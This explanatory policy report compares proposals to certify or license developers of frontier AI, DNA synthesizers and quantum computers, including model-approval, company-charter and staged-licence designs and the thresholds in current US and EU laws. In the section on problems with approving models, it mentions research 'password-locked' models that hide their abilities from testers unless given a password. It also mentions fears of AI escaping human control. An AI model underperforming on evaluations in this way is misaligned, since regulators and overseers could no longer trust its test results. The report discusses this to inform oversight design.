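# Certifying the developers of advanced AI systems, DNA synthesizers and quantum computers

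## What certifying developers means and who proposed it

Developer certification is a form of regulation in which an authority, or a body it recognises, judges whether an organisation is fit to build a given technology. If the law makes the certificate compulsory, organisations without one may not build the technology. Airlines and nuclear operators have long needed comparable permission to carry passengers or run a reactor. Since 2023, some technologists and legislators have wanted something similar for companies that build the most capable AI systems, and one proposal also covers the makers of DNA synthesizers and quantum computers.

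The wider proposal appears in *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, was running another AI company, Inflection AI, when the book came out, and later became head of Microsoft AI. The book ends with ten steps for keeping powerful technologies under control. In the step on government, Suleyman and Bhaskar write that the most sophisticated AI systems, synthesizers and quantum computers should be "produced only by responsible certified developers". Their licence would require these developers to meet security and safety standards by following set rules, assessing risks, keeping records and closely monitoring their systems in use. The passage is short, in a step that also covers tax reform, and reads as a principle for others to work out.

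In an interview with Axios that month, *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), Suleyman said governments should license powerful AI systems. He gave the example of aircraft, which he thought were "unbelievably safe" because of "an extremely strict licensing regime". He also thought the reasoning behind American export controls on chips for China could apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI. Yet in an extract from his book published at the same time, *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), he treated the comparison with cars, planes and medicines as too easy. He wrote that regulators prepare for what they can anticipate, but new technologies keep surprising them.

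### Certificates, licences, registration and approval

Suleyman and Bhaskar write "certified" in one sentence and "license" in the next as if they meant the same thing, but how binding a scheme is depends on whether it certifies developers or licenses them.

A study of certification in developing economies by PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, defines *certification* as written assurance from an independent third party that a product, service, process, person or system meets certain requirements. For example, an organic label on a jar of honey means that an inspector has checked the beekeeper's methods, but a beekeeper without the label may still sell honey. A *licence*, such as a driving licence, is legal permission to do something that is otherwise forbidden. A certificate for AI developers would therefore change little for a company willing to do without one, unless a statute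 made it mandatory, like a licence.

*Registration* is less demanding than certification. For example, the founders of a new company enter its name, address and directors in a public register, and the clerk who accepts the form does not judge whether the business is sound. *Approval regulation* is stricter than certification and applies to the product. A drug company, for instance, may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has accepted the evidence that it is safe and works.

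When asked on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 which duties the law should impose on AI companies, Suleyman listed declarations of how large their latest models were, a framework to keep models from coaching people in making weapons, and a ban on using models for electioneering. The first is close to registration, the other two are rules of conduct, and none requires a licence.

"Developer" can also mean an individual person. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) found licensing individual data scientists and AI developers unpromising, mainly because attempts to license software engineers had gone badly. It found schemes for people who build high-risk tools, such as facial recognition for the police, slightly more promising. Its evidence concerns professional licences for individuals, so it is of little help in judging whether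 a government could certify a company, which has premises, accounts and computers that an inspector can examine.

### The three technologies and the harm people fear

Advanced AI systems learn from very large amounts of text and other data, and can then write, produce software, analyse images and carry out tasks. Developers train them on thousands of specialised chips. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Suleyman described two dangers. One is misuse, where someone who means harm gets expert help that was previously out of reach. The other is autonomy, where a system that sets its own goals or rewrites its own code escapes human control. In 2023 he thought misuse was the nearer problem and loss of control was about a decade away, but he admitted that people in his field are bad at such estimates.

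A DNA synthesizer makes strands of DNA from a sequence the user enters. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop medicines, vaccines and industrial enzymes. The fear is that someone could use it to help create a dangerous pathogen and cause a pandemic, deliberately or accidentally. Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a university seminar at which a speaker said that a synthesizer small enough for a garage bench cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, and that a single person today probably has the capacity to kill a billion people. The audience refused to believe it. Suleyman and Bhaskar take this as a sign that people avoid thinking about frightening possibilities, though some listeners may just have doubted the number. Much work separates a strand of DNA from a working pathogen, and how worried one should be depends a good deal on the skill that work requires.

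Quantum computers use the behaviour of matter at very small scales to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers. In 2019 Google announced that one of its quantum computers had taken seconds to do a calculation that the company estimated would take a conventional computer ten thousand years. Suleyman and Bhaskar think the most important near-term use is modelling molecules and chemical reactions. The best-known fear is that a quantum computer far larger than Google's 2019 machine could break much of the encryption that now protects bank transfers, software updates and government communications. This would not kill anyone directly, which sets quantum computers somewhat apart from advanced AI systems and DNA synthesizers.

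### Why Suleyman put them together

The main reason is that the technologies help advance one another. In the book, AI and synthetic biology are at the centre of a coming "wave", and quantum computing is one of several surrounding technologies that speed up the rest. Robotics and new sources of energy are also in that surrounding group, but the sentence on certified developers omits them, so its list looks more like a set of examples than a carefully drawn scope.

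Suleyman and Bhaskar also say that the wave as a whole has four features: a small actor can have an enormous effect, development is very fast, the technologies have many uses, and they operate with growing autonomy. AI has all four, but DNA synthesizers and quantum computers have practically no autonomy.

A better way to compare the three is the set of questions Suleyman offers for judging how far a society can contain a technology, by which he means keeping meaningful control over it, including the ability to stop a use or deny access to dangerous people. There are nine:

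- Does it have many uses or one? A nuclear weapon has a single purpose and a computer has countless ones.
- Is it moving from physical form to digital form? Digital things change faster and are harder to track.
- Are its price and complexity falling, and how quickly? Transistors became cheap, while fighter jets did not.
- Are there safe alternatives? Governments could ban CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer refrigerants existed.
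- Can a small actor do outsized damage with it, as a drone swarm might against a conventional army?
- Can it learn or operate without human oversight?
- Does it give a country a large strategic advantage? Chemical weapons give little, so states find them easier to renounce.
- Does it favour attack or defence? The V-2 missile helped attackers in the Second World War and radar helped defenders.
- Do scarce materials, machines or skills hold it back? Advanced chips depend on all of these.

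AI is about as general as a technology can be. A DNA synthesizer does one job, but the DNA it makes can go into a very wide range of products. Quantum computers seem the most specific of the three, because they outperform ordinary computers only on certain kinds of calculation.

The three technologies differ more sharply in price. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that developers in 2023 could get the abilities of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), from models with 1.5 or 2 billion. That makes a model much cheaper to run, although he noted that the computation needed to train it falls far less. Benchtop synthesizers have become cheap enough for a small laboratory. (The fall in genome costs from $1 billion in 2003 to under $1,000 by 2022 was for reading DNA, which is a different process from writing it.) Quantum computers are still closer to the fighter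 jet in price, since Google's machine had to run at temperatures colder than the coldest parts of outer space.

Certifying AI developers makes most sense before a model is finished, while control of the technology still depends on physical hardware. A finished model is a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can make more. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, argued in a Washington Post article that a single theft or leak could make a system's spread impossible to prevent. His example, as GlobeSt (2023) reported, was a version of Meta's LLaMA model that leaked online and that the company could not remove from the internet. Building a model, however, requires a large and visible physical operation. Suleyman made the same point to Axios when he said that these systems are "grounded in chips". TechCentral reported that he suggested the United States should make every buyer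 of Nvidia's chips accept at least the safety commitments that AI companies had made voluntarily in 2023.

An authority can easily find the manufacturer of a DNA synthesizer, but the machine then goes to a buyer's laboratory, and certifying the manufacturer gives no assurance about what the buyer makes. The book's main remedy is instead to screen all DNA synthesis, which it proposes in the step on audits. Quantum computers are the easiest of the three to supervise because they remain large physical installations. The harm feared from them would require much better machines than existed when Suleyman wrote.

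Advanced AI systems, DNA synthesizers and quantum computers have less in common than grouping them in one sentence suggests. Rules on a company's security, record-keeping and risk assessment could carry over from one technology to another, but each would need its own test of what counts as a dangerous machine.

### Doubts about the proposal

Suleyman himself expects regulation to fall short. In his essay he writes that it does not stop accidents or determined bad actors, or change the strategic pressure on states to get ahead of their rivals. Reviewers were harsher about the ten steps. In *AI's Wave*, a review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024) found many of them deeply naive. They considered the steps on governments and treaties less far-fetched, because the European Parliament and the US Congress had begun to act on such ideas. They also asked whether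 any nation or international body could detect dangerous AI development outside the rules. This question is central to certification, since a ban on uncertified building does little if nobody can find the builders. A reviewer for the US Air University thought bureaucracy and cost made most of the steps unattainable, which is plausible, but the reviewer estimated neither.

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that technology always breaks out where demand exists, yet they also ask governments to decide who may produce it. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises the first claim, arguing that Suleyman avoids saying the universe has a direction only by turning "technology" into a single giant force with a fate of its own. If the criticism is right, certification has better prospects than the book's gloomier chapters suggest. The book itself provides some support for this view, since it credits the containment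 of nuclear weapons to deliberate policy as well as to their cost and complexity.

Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that he had "a bit of a total conflict of interest", because he had raised a great deal of money to build large models and was arguing for limits on what others could do. He meant limits on open release, which is publishing a model so that anyone can download and run it. The same worry applies to a licence, because established companies can afford one more easily than newcomers can.

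### The idea in the US Senate

Licensing had reached Congress before the book appeared in September 2023. On 8 March 2023, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), Matheny told the Senate's homeland security committee that commercial companies outside the usual national-security arrangements were driving AI, that the technology was outpacing government policy, and that most of the expertise needed to assess it was in the private sector. Many later proposals started from this diagnosis. In the August article that GlobeSt described, Matheny himself proposed overseeing three points in the supply chain: hardware, training and deployment.

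Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the word "licensing" to a much larger audience at a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him as favouring "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of sophistication, while The Washington Times (2023) quoted "licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. The difference matters because a company could register by filling in a form, but it could fail a test. The law firm Pillsbury noted that senators from both parties, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a new federal AI agency at the hearing, and that there were calls for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

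Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, then worked on a common framework. At a hearing in July, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript, Blumenthal listed the ideas he thought both parties could accept: licensing for companies doing high-risk AI development, testing and auditing by objective third parties or preferably a new public body, transparency about the limits and use of models, and legal limits on some uses, including in elections and nuclear warfare. Because the licence attaches to the company, this proposal is closer to Suleyman's certified developer than Altman's version was. Tech Policy Press reported that a witness at a further hearing that year asked for licences for advanced models and an independent agency to oversee them. The framework set out principles, and Congress did not enact it.

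Industry support for such rules did not last. Suleyman had told Axios that companies would be "welcoming government in" once their models were 100 times larger than the leading ones of 2023. He told 80,000 Hours that Inflection would train at that scale within 18 months, or by about early 2025. In May 2025, Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing on competition with China. This time, Fortune (2025) reported, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI.

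None of these Senate proposals covered DNA synthesizers or quantum computers, and no scheme covering all three technologies exists anywhere. Anyone designing one has to combine separate laws and bills: the FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) and state laws for AI developers, screening rules for synthetic DNA, and export controls for quantum computers.

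## Choosing whether to approve the developer, the product or the activity

The designer of a certification scheme first has to decide what to certify. In aviation, airlines need permission to operate, pilots hold personal licences, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a *type certificate* for the design of each new aircraft and a *production certificate* for the factory that builds it. In AI, a government could approve individual engineers, the company that employs them, each model, or each stage of the work, such as training or releasing a model.

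### Licensing individual engineers

A personal licence would let an authority exclude people with a history of, say, stealing trade secrets. It would also give engineers a reason to refuse dangerous instructions, because they could lose the right to practise. But managers usually make the most important decisions, such as how much to spend on security, how long to test a model and when it is ready for release. The authority would also have to examine thousands of people, and it is unclear what the exams should cover, since methods of training and testing models change so quickly. Licensing software engineers also has a poor record.

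Checks on individuals work better as a condition of approving the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of American nuclear plants, where each site needs an operating licence and staff need security clearances and formal training. Regulators could similarly require an AI company to vet the employees who can copy a model, a much smaller group than those who write code.

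### Approving each model, on the pattern of aircraft

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed plan for approving AI models one at a time. It adapts the FAA's type certification to AI, with a hypothetical regulator called the Federal AI Administration. A model enters the process if its developer plans to train it with more than 10^26 operations. The process has five phases, and the developer may not move on to the next until the regulator agrees.

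1. Ideation. The company discusses its plans informally with the regulator and reports how much computation it expects to use. Projects below the threshold normally leave the process here.
2. Before training. The company applies for a training authorization. It describes the model, its data and its intended uses, gives a timetable, predicts what the model will be able to do at various points in training, and shows that its safety measures and data centres are adequate. A board of officials and independent experts checks the application.
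3. Training. The company tests saved intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, against its predictions. Meanwhile the regulator and the company write the *certification basis*, which is the list of requirements the finished model must meet, and agree on experiments to test each one.
4. Showing compliance. The company runs the experiments and argues that the results satisfy every requirement. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without revealing in advance which ones. If the evidence holds up, it issues a *model deployment card* that states where and how the company may use the model. Any other deployment is illegal.
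5. After deployment. The company and the regulator retest the model periodically, the company reports incidents, and inspectors visit. The regulator can fine the company, or suspend or revoke the certificate.

The predictions in phase two give the company a reason to learn how its models develop. If it predicts too much capability, it has to pay for security it does not need. If it predicts too little, the model will exceed the forecast, and the board can tighten security or pause training. The predictions also give the regulator a warning before training ends.

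The certification basis is harder to transfer from aircraft to AI. FAA requirements can be extremely specific. For example, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent from 400 feet above the take-off surface, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for designs with unusual features, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. Salvador wants the same combination of standard requirements for all large AI models and extra ones for new abilities that appear during training. A model that only trusted employees will use might face fewer requirements on bias than one open to the public.

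The plan also uses an idea from production certification. The regulator could certify a data centre in advance to a given security level, and the company could then train any model there that requires that level or a lower one. So even this product-by-product scheme includes some approval of the developer's premises.

*Certified Safe* cites American commercial aviation as evidence that type certification works. At the time of writing, the industry had seen two deaths since 2010. That count excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. Boeing had persuaded the FAA to waive one requirement and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Type certification has a good record overall, but it depends on manufacturers telling the regulator the truth.

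### Five problems with approving models

Salvador identifies five main problems with the plan, and rates all of them as needing significant further work.

Unauthorised deployment matters most for the choice between approving the model and approving the company. Once supervised training ends, a company could copy the model and let its own engineers use it without a deployment card. It could also have one model certified and run another. Tests might also miss what a model can do, because researchers have built "password-locked" models that imitate a weaker model unless the user supplies a password. Salvador would rely partly on whistleblowers. Volkswagen put software that cheated emissions tests into 11 million vehicles, and regulators learned of it from an employee who ignored his supervisors' instructions.

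Proving that a model is safe raises two more problems. First, someone has to list requirements that together make a model safe enough to deploy. The FAA has decades of accidents to learn from, but the worst harms from AI have not happened yet and people may not foresee them. Several small failures might also combine in a way that no single requirement covers. Second, each requirement needs an experiment that reliably shows whether the model meets it. Showing that a model will never help anyone make a weapon is much harder than measuring how steeply an aircraft climbs, because an untested prompt may get the model to help.

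The fourth problem is that training computation is an imperfect filter, since better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. The fifth is delay. Salvador expects only a few applications a year, but that estimate is out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States. If each released a new model every three months, the regulator would receive 20 to 40 applications a year. In 2022 the median review time for a new drug in the United States was 11 months. If AI reviews took as long, the regulator would have about 18 to 37 applications open at once, and a developer would have finished three newer models before it could release the first.

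AI experiments run much faster than clinical trials, so reviews would probably take less than 11 months. Even if each took three months, five to ten would be under way at any time, and each would require scarce experts. The FAA employs more than 1,400 people in its aircraft certification service. An AI regulator could start with far fewer, but it would have to compete with the companies it regulates to hire them.

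### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should focus on the companies that build the most powerful systems. They separate the question of which companies fall under the rules from the question of what the rules cover. Their sample text would apply to any company or individual that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rules would cover the company's conduct as a whole, including how it handles its models.

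They argue that some of the worst failures have little to do with any particular model. A company might fail to protect an important training method, allowing a foreign government to steal it and build its own powerful models. A poorly vetted employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Managers might quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures. A regulator that looked only at models could approve every one and miss all of these problems.

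A developer's internal use of its models is hard to regulate through rules on individual models, for a similar reason. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. The risk depends partly on the model, but also on the staff, trading strategies and other software used with it. In another example, a company has a very capable model that lacks the non-public data useful for making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some of it. Each model might pass a test on its own, but the two could be dangerous together.

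Approving each new model also requires defining what counts as new. Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software. Requiring approval for every small change is unworkable, but a looser definition may miss a change that matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything it trains, stores or deploys. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model.

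AI developers have been compared with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, while a drug that has left the factory normally stays as safe as it was. The comparison fits models that run on the developer's own computers well, because the company can change the safeguards at any time. It is weaker for models that anyone can download, which are closer to the drug because the developer cannot recall the copies. Checking these models before release is therefore much more valuable.

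Rules aimed at companies also have gaps. A careful, well-run company can still train a dangerous model, and a certificate based on its procedures would not reveal that. Spending thresholds leave out smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating the largest companies would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer. They are less worried that a company would split itself up to stay under the $1 billion threshold. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and a split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier.

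A government can regulate a company without certifying it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible requirements, from publishing information, to appointing a chief risk officer or hiring independent auditors, to continuous oversight like that of a nuclear plant. They endorse none in particular, and only those at the strict end would make a company get permission to operate. Their argument is a good reason to put duties on the company, but requiring approval first needs a separate justification.

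### A charter like a bank's

On 1 October 2026, Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives from Washington state, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, which borrows its licensing system from the oversight of national banks. To operate in the United States, an AI company would, in her words, "have to obtain a public charter". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reported in late November that the framework had not yet been introduced as a bill.

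Under Jayapal's proposal, a company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress. Smaller companies would also need a charter, but would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees. The $1 billion threshold is based on a company's value, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure is based on a year's research spending. A company can be worth $1 billion while spending a small fraction of that on research.

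Every charter would need reapproval after ten years. Until then, executives would sign safety and compliance certifications each quarter under penalty of perjury. This would make particular people answerable for what the company tells the government, without requiring every engineer to pass an examination. It could also discourage secret internal use if the certifications had to cover it, since an executive who concealed such use would be committing a crime. Ten years is a long time in AI, so most of the supervision would have to come from these certifications and the authority's own oversight.

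The framework also includes product approval. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government testing facilities and receive federal approval before release. Other requirements go well beyond safety. Company boards would have to include a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. Each requirement makes a charter more burdensome and gives more people a reason to oppose it. Congress would also have to vote on individual companies, and political favour could count for as much as safety in those votes.

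The largest gap is that Jayapal has not defined "AI company". Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the definition would determine which businesses need charters and what they must separate. Amazon, whose headquarters are in her district, would presumably count because it runs data centres, offers access to AI models through its cloud service and develops its own models. A hospital that adapts an existing model to its own records might also count, and so might a start-up with two employees, because there is no minimum size.

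### Licensing each stage of the work

Another approach is to license activities. A *development licence* permits a developer to train a model, and a *deployment licence* permits the model to be put to use. Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed approval at both points in a 2023 white paper on frontier AI regulation. *Certified Safe* notes that they suggested subsidies so that smaller organisations could afford to comply.

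Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, adds a licence for the hardware, which gives the same three points of control that Matheny proposed in 2023. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where training takes place, while OpenAI would need one to develop a model in them and another to offer the finished model to customers. The advantage is that each duty falls on the company able to carry it out. Microsoft can secure the building, for instance, and OpenAI can test the model.

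A government could also require only a deployment licence and refuse it to any company that had trained its model carelessly. This would be cheaper, because the regulator would make one decision instead of the three the full scheme needs. But Smith warns that a rival country could steal a model from an insecure data centre during training. Refusing the licence afterwards would punish the developer without getting the model back. A company that never meant to sell the model would not care about the refusal.

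The campaign group ControlAI divides the work differently. In ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an independent US agency would issue three kinds of licence:

- A training licence, for developers who want to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. They would have to submit plans for managing its risks, including how to shut it down.
- A compute licence, for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
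- An application licence, for developers who build products on a licensed model. They would declare the purpose and the sector, and an application substantially similar to one the agency had already licensed would get automatic approval.

The compute licence applies at a much smaller scale than the training licence. A data centre running at the limit of 10^17 operations per second would need about three years to perform 10^25 operations. The low limit makes it harder to spread a large training run over several small sites, but it would also require licences for many data centres that could never train a frontier model on their own. The application licence could be even more expensive, because far more companies build products on AI models than train them. ControlAI wants this licence partly to stop a developer from building a dangerous general-purpose model while seeking approval for one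 narrow use.

### One model under each design

To see how much the choice matters, suppose a company is worth $30 billion and spends $2 billion a year on AI research. From January to March, it uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model in a rented data centre. From April to June, only its own engineers use the model, to write software and help design the next one. The company releases the model to the public on 1 July.

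| Design | Before training in January | Before internal use in April | Before public release in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal licences for engineers | Engineers need licences; the model needs no approval | No approval | No approval |
| Approval before sale, as for drugs | No approval | No approval | Approval |
| Aircraft-style model certification | Training authorization | Deployment card for internal use | Approval for wider use |
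| Disclosure duties on large developers | No approval | No approval, but possibly a report | No approval, but possibly a report |
| National AI charter | Charter from Congress | No new approval | Approval if the system is high-risk |
| Hardware, development and deployment licences | Hardware and development licences | Depends on the meaning of "deploy" | Deployment licence |
| ControlAI's three tiers | Training and compute licences | Unclear | Application licence for products built on the model |

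The designs differ most in April. If the company needs approval only for sale, it can use its most powerful model for three months before anyone outside the company judges it. Under the charter framework, at least one sworn certification would be due in that time, but nobody would have to approve the model. In Smith's example, the final licence covers use by customers, so it would leave out internal use, though a statute could define deployment more broadly.

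Only *Certified Safe* clearly requires a decision in April. The January authorization permits only training, so the engineers would have to wait for a deployment card, and a card limited to internal use would not cover the July release. An expensive model would sit unused while the regulator checked the results. Under ControlAI's plan, it is uncertain whether the engineers' own tools would need an application licence. But ControlAI also wants to prohibit AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, which would rule out using the model to help design its successor, whatever licences the company held.

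A law meant to cover internal use should define deployment as any use beyond testing, inside or outside the company. The regulator would still need a way to detect internal use, because the public cannot see a model running on a company's own computers. Enforcement would therefore depend on inspections, protected whistleblowers and honest records, all of which concern the company's conduct.

### When to require two approvals

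Certifying a company and also approving its products is worthwhile when either could fail even though the other seems fine, and when a product test is good enough to justify refusing approval. Without such a test, product approval adds delay and perhaps false confidence.

For AI, the company certificate should come first, since it can cover theft, insider threats and internal use without a new decision for each model. Full model approval makes sense only for models likely to have dangerous abilities that testers know how to measure, and for models that the developer intends to publish for download. A minor update to a model already in use could go ahead after the developer notifies the regulator. Salvador also allows lighter requirements for less risky models, depending on the company's history and how new the design is. If ten companies produced a total of 40 models a year and one in five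 needed full review, the regulator would have to examine eight models instead of 40.

Product approval suits DNA synthesizers better. A manufacturer sells many copies of the same machine, so one review can cover them all, and an inspector can test whether the machine blocks the sequences it should. The manufacturer would still need a certificate for its production and software updates, much as an aircraft factory does. Buyers may need separate rules, like the registration already required of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

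The case for approving both the developer and the product is weaker for quantum computers, because their designs are still changing and the machines people fear do not exist yet. A regulator would not expect to find a danger by testing today's machines, so it would do better to track the companies and how quickly their machines are improving.

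## Deciding which AI developers are covered

A law that requires AI companies to hold a certificate has to define which companies it covers, and Jayapal's framework does not yet do so. Other laws and bills use one or more of four tests: the computation used to train a model, the company's revenue, its spending on AI, and what the model can do. A developer that falls outside the definition may have no duties under the law, so a small difference in the definition's wording can matter more than the duties themselves.

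### The four tests

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is commonly estimated from either the hardware or the model. On the hardware side, 20,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second together perform 8 × 10^18 a second and reach 10^26 in about 145 days. On the model side, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each *token*, a word or piece of a word in the training text. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 operations.

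A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, which suits licensing because the company has to know in advance whether it needs a licence. The drawback is that this number measures the amount of computation used in training, while the law is concerned with danger. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that computation is easier to observe than capability and tends to rise with new abilities, but that some high-risk systems may fall below the threshold.

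Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and a revenue test exempts universities and small firms. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company is building, since investors can fund years of research before the company has anything to sell.

Spending on AI is a more relevant measure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. It does not list the cost of running finished models for customers, so a company that uses one data centre for both development and customer use would have to divide the cost, with some discretion over how. Spending on security and evaluation, which a regulator would most like to see rise, also brings a developer closer to the threshold, though the effect is probably small.

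Capability tests measure what a model can do, for example whether it can help a novice plan a cyberattack. They are the most relevant of the four and the hardest to write into a law.

### Where current laws and bills draw the line

The figure of 10^26 operations appears in almost all the American texts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The European Union chose a figure ten times lower and also lets its regulator designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

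| Law or bill | Model test | Company test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | None | Law |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year, for the heavier duties | Law |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Law, not yet in effect |
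| Illinois SB 315 | Similar in structure to California and New York | Similar in structure to California and New York | Law |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Over 10^26 | None | Senate bill, not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Over 10^26 | None | House bill, under revision |
| FRONTIER Act, large frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | As above |
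| FRONTIER Act, very large frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | As above |
| Anthropic's proposal | "Very large" models | Over $500 million AI revenue a year, or over $1 billion AI research spending a year | Private draft, not introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing at US cloud prices | At least $500 million revenue from the system in the previous year | House bill, in committee |

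California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought its definitions close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. CSIS says it shares many features with the other two laws but also requires an outside review. A Utah bill with the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million a year, passed a House committee unanimously but died in the state Senate after the White House objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

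The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. They divided the draft into separate bills because a single bill of that breadth would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and to the Science Committee for the parts within its remit (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). By 18 November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

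The bill will probably change. Trahan published an outline of a new version on 19 November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. She had not released the full text by the end of November, so the table uses the July bill's thresholds. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a Republican president could still veto what they pass.

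Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. The bill turns the policy framework that Anthropic published in June into legislative language, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) takes the figures in the table from that framework. Anthropic has an obvious interest in which developers are covered. Its test would cover Anthropic as well as well-funded rivals that have not started selling anything.

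### Three developers compared

Suppose three companies offer their models in both the United States and the European Union.

- Developer A is one year old. It has earned $30 million, spent $1.2 billion on AI and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.
- Developer B has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations.
- Developer C earned $6 billion last year, spent $12 billion on AI and trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

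| Law or bill | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Basic duties only | No | All duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Below the revenue line | No | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably as in California | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier only | No | Very large tier |
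| Anthropic's proposal | Yes, because of its spending | Probably not | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large only if it passes thresholds for both revenue and spending. Developer A has spent $200 million more than the bill requires, but its revenue is $20 million too low. It would therefore have to publish information about its models and report serious incidents, but would not need the safety framework and yearly audit that apply to large developers. Anthropic's test requires a developer to pass a threshold for only one of these measures, so A's spending is enough for it to be covered, provided that a model of 2 × 10^26 operations counts as very large.

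The period over which money is counted also matters. The FRONTIER Act adds up revenue and spending over the previous 36 months and repeats the calculation on the first day of each month. If A keeps earning $2.5 million a month, its total will pass $50 million about nine months from now, and A will move into the large tier. If A had been earning at that rate for three years, its total would be $90 million and it would already be in the large tier. The bill's $50 million revenue threshold averages about $17 million a year, far below California's $500 million. Its spending threshold averages about $333 million a year, a third of what Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

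The revenue requirement seems to achieve little in a case like this. A company that can spend $1.2 billion on AI can afford an auditor, and having few paying customers doesn't make its model safer. Spending alone would be a better test for the large tier, with revenue as an alternative for companies whose spending is hard to trace.

The opposite mismatch could affect a fourth company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years. If it has trained a model above 10^26, California would treat it as large but the FRONTIER Act would not. The July bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The company could therefore lose its heavier state duties without gaining any federal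 ones. Trahan's November outline would remove much of this problem because it would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

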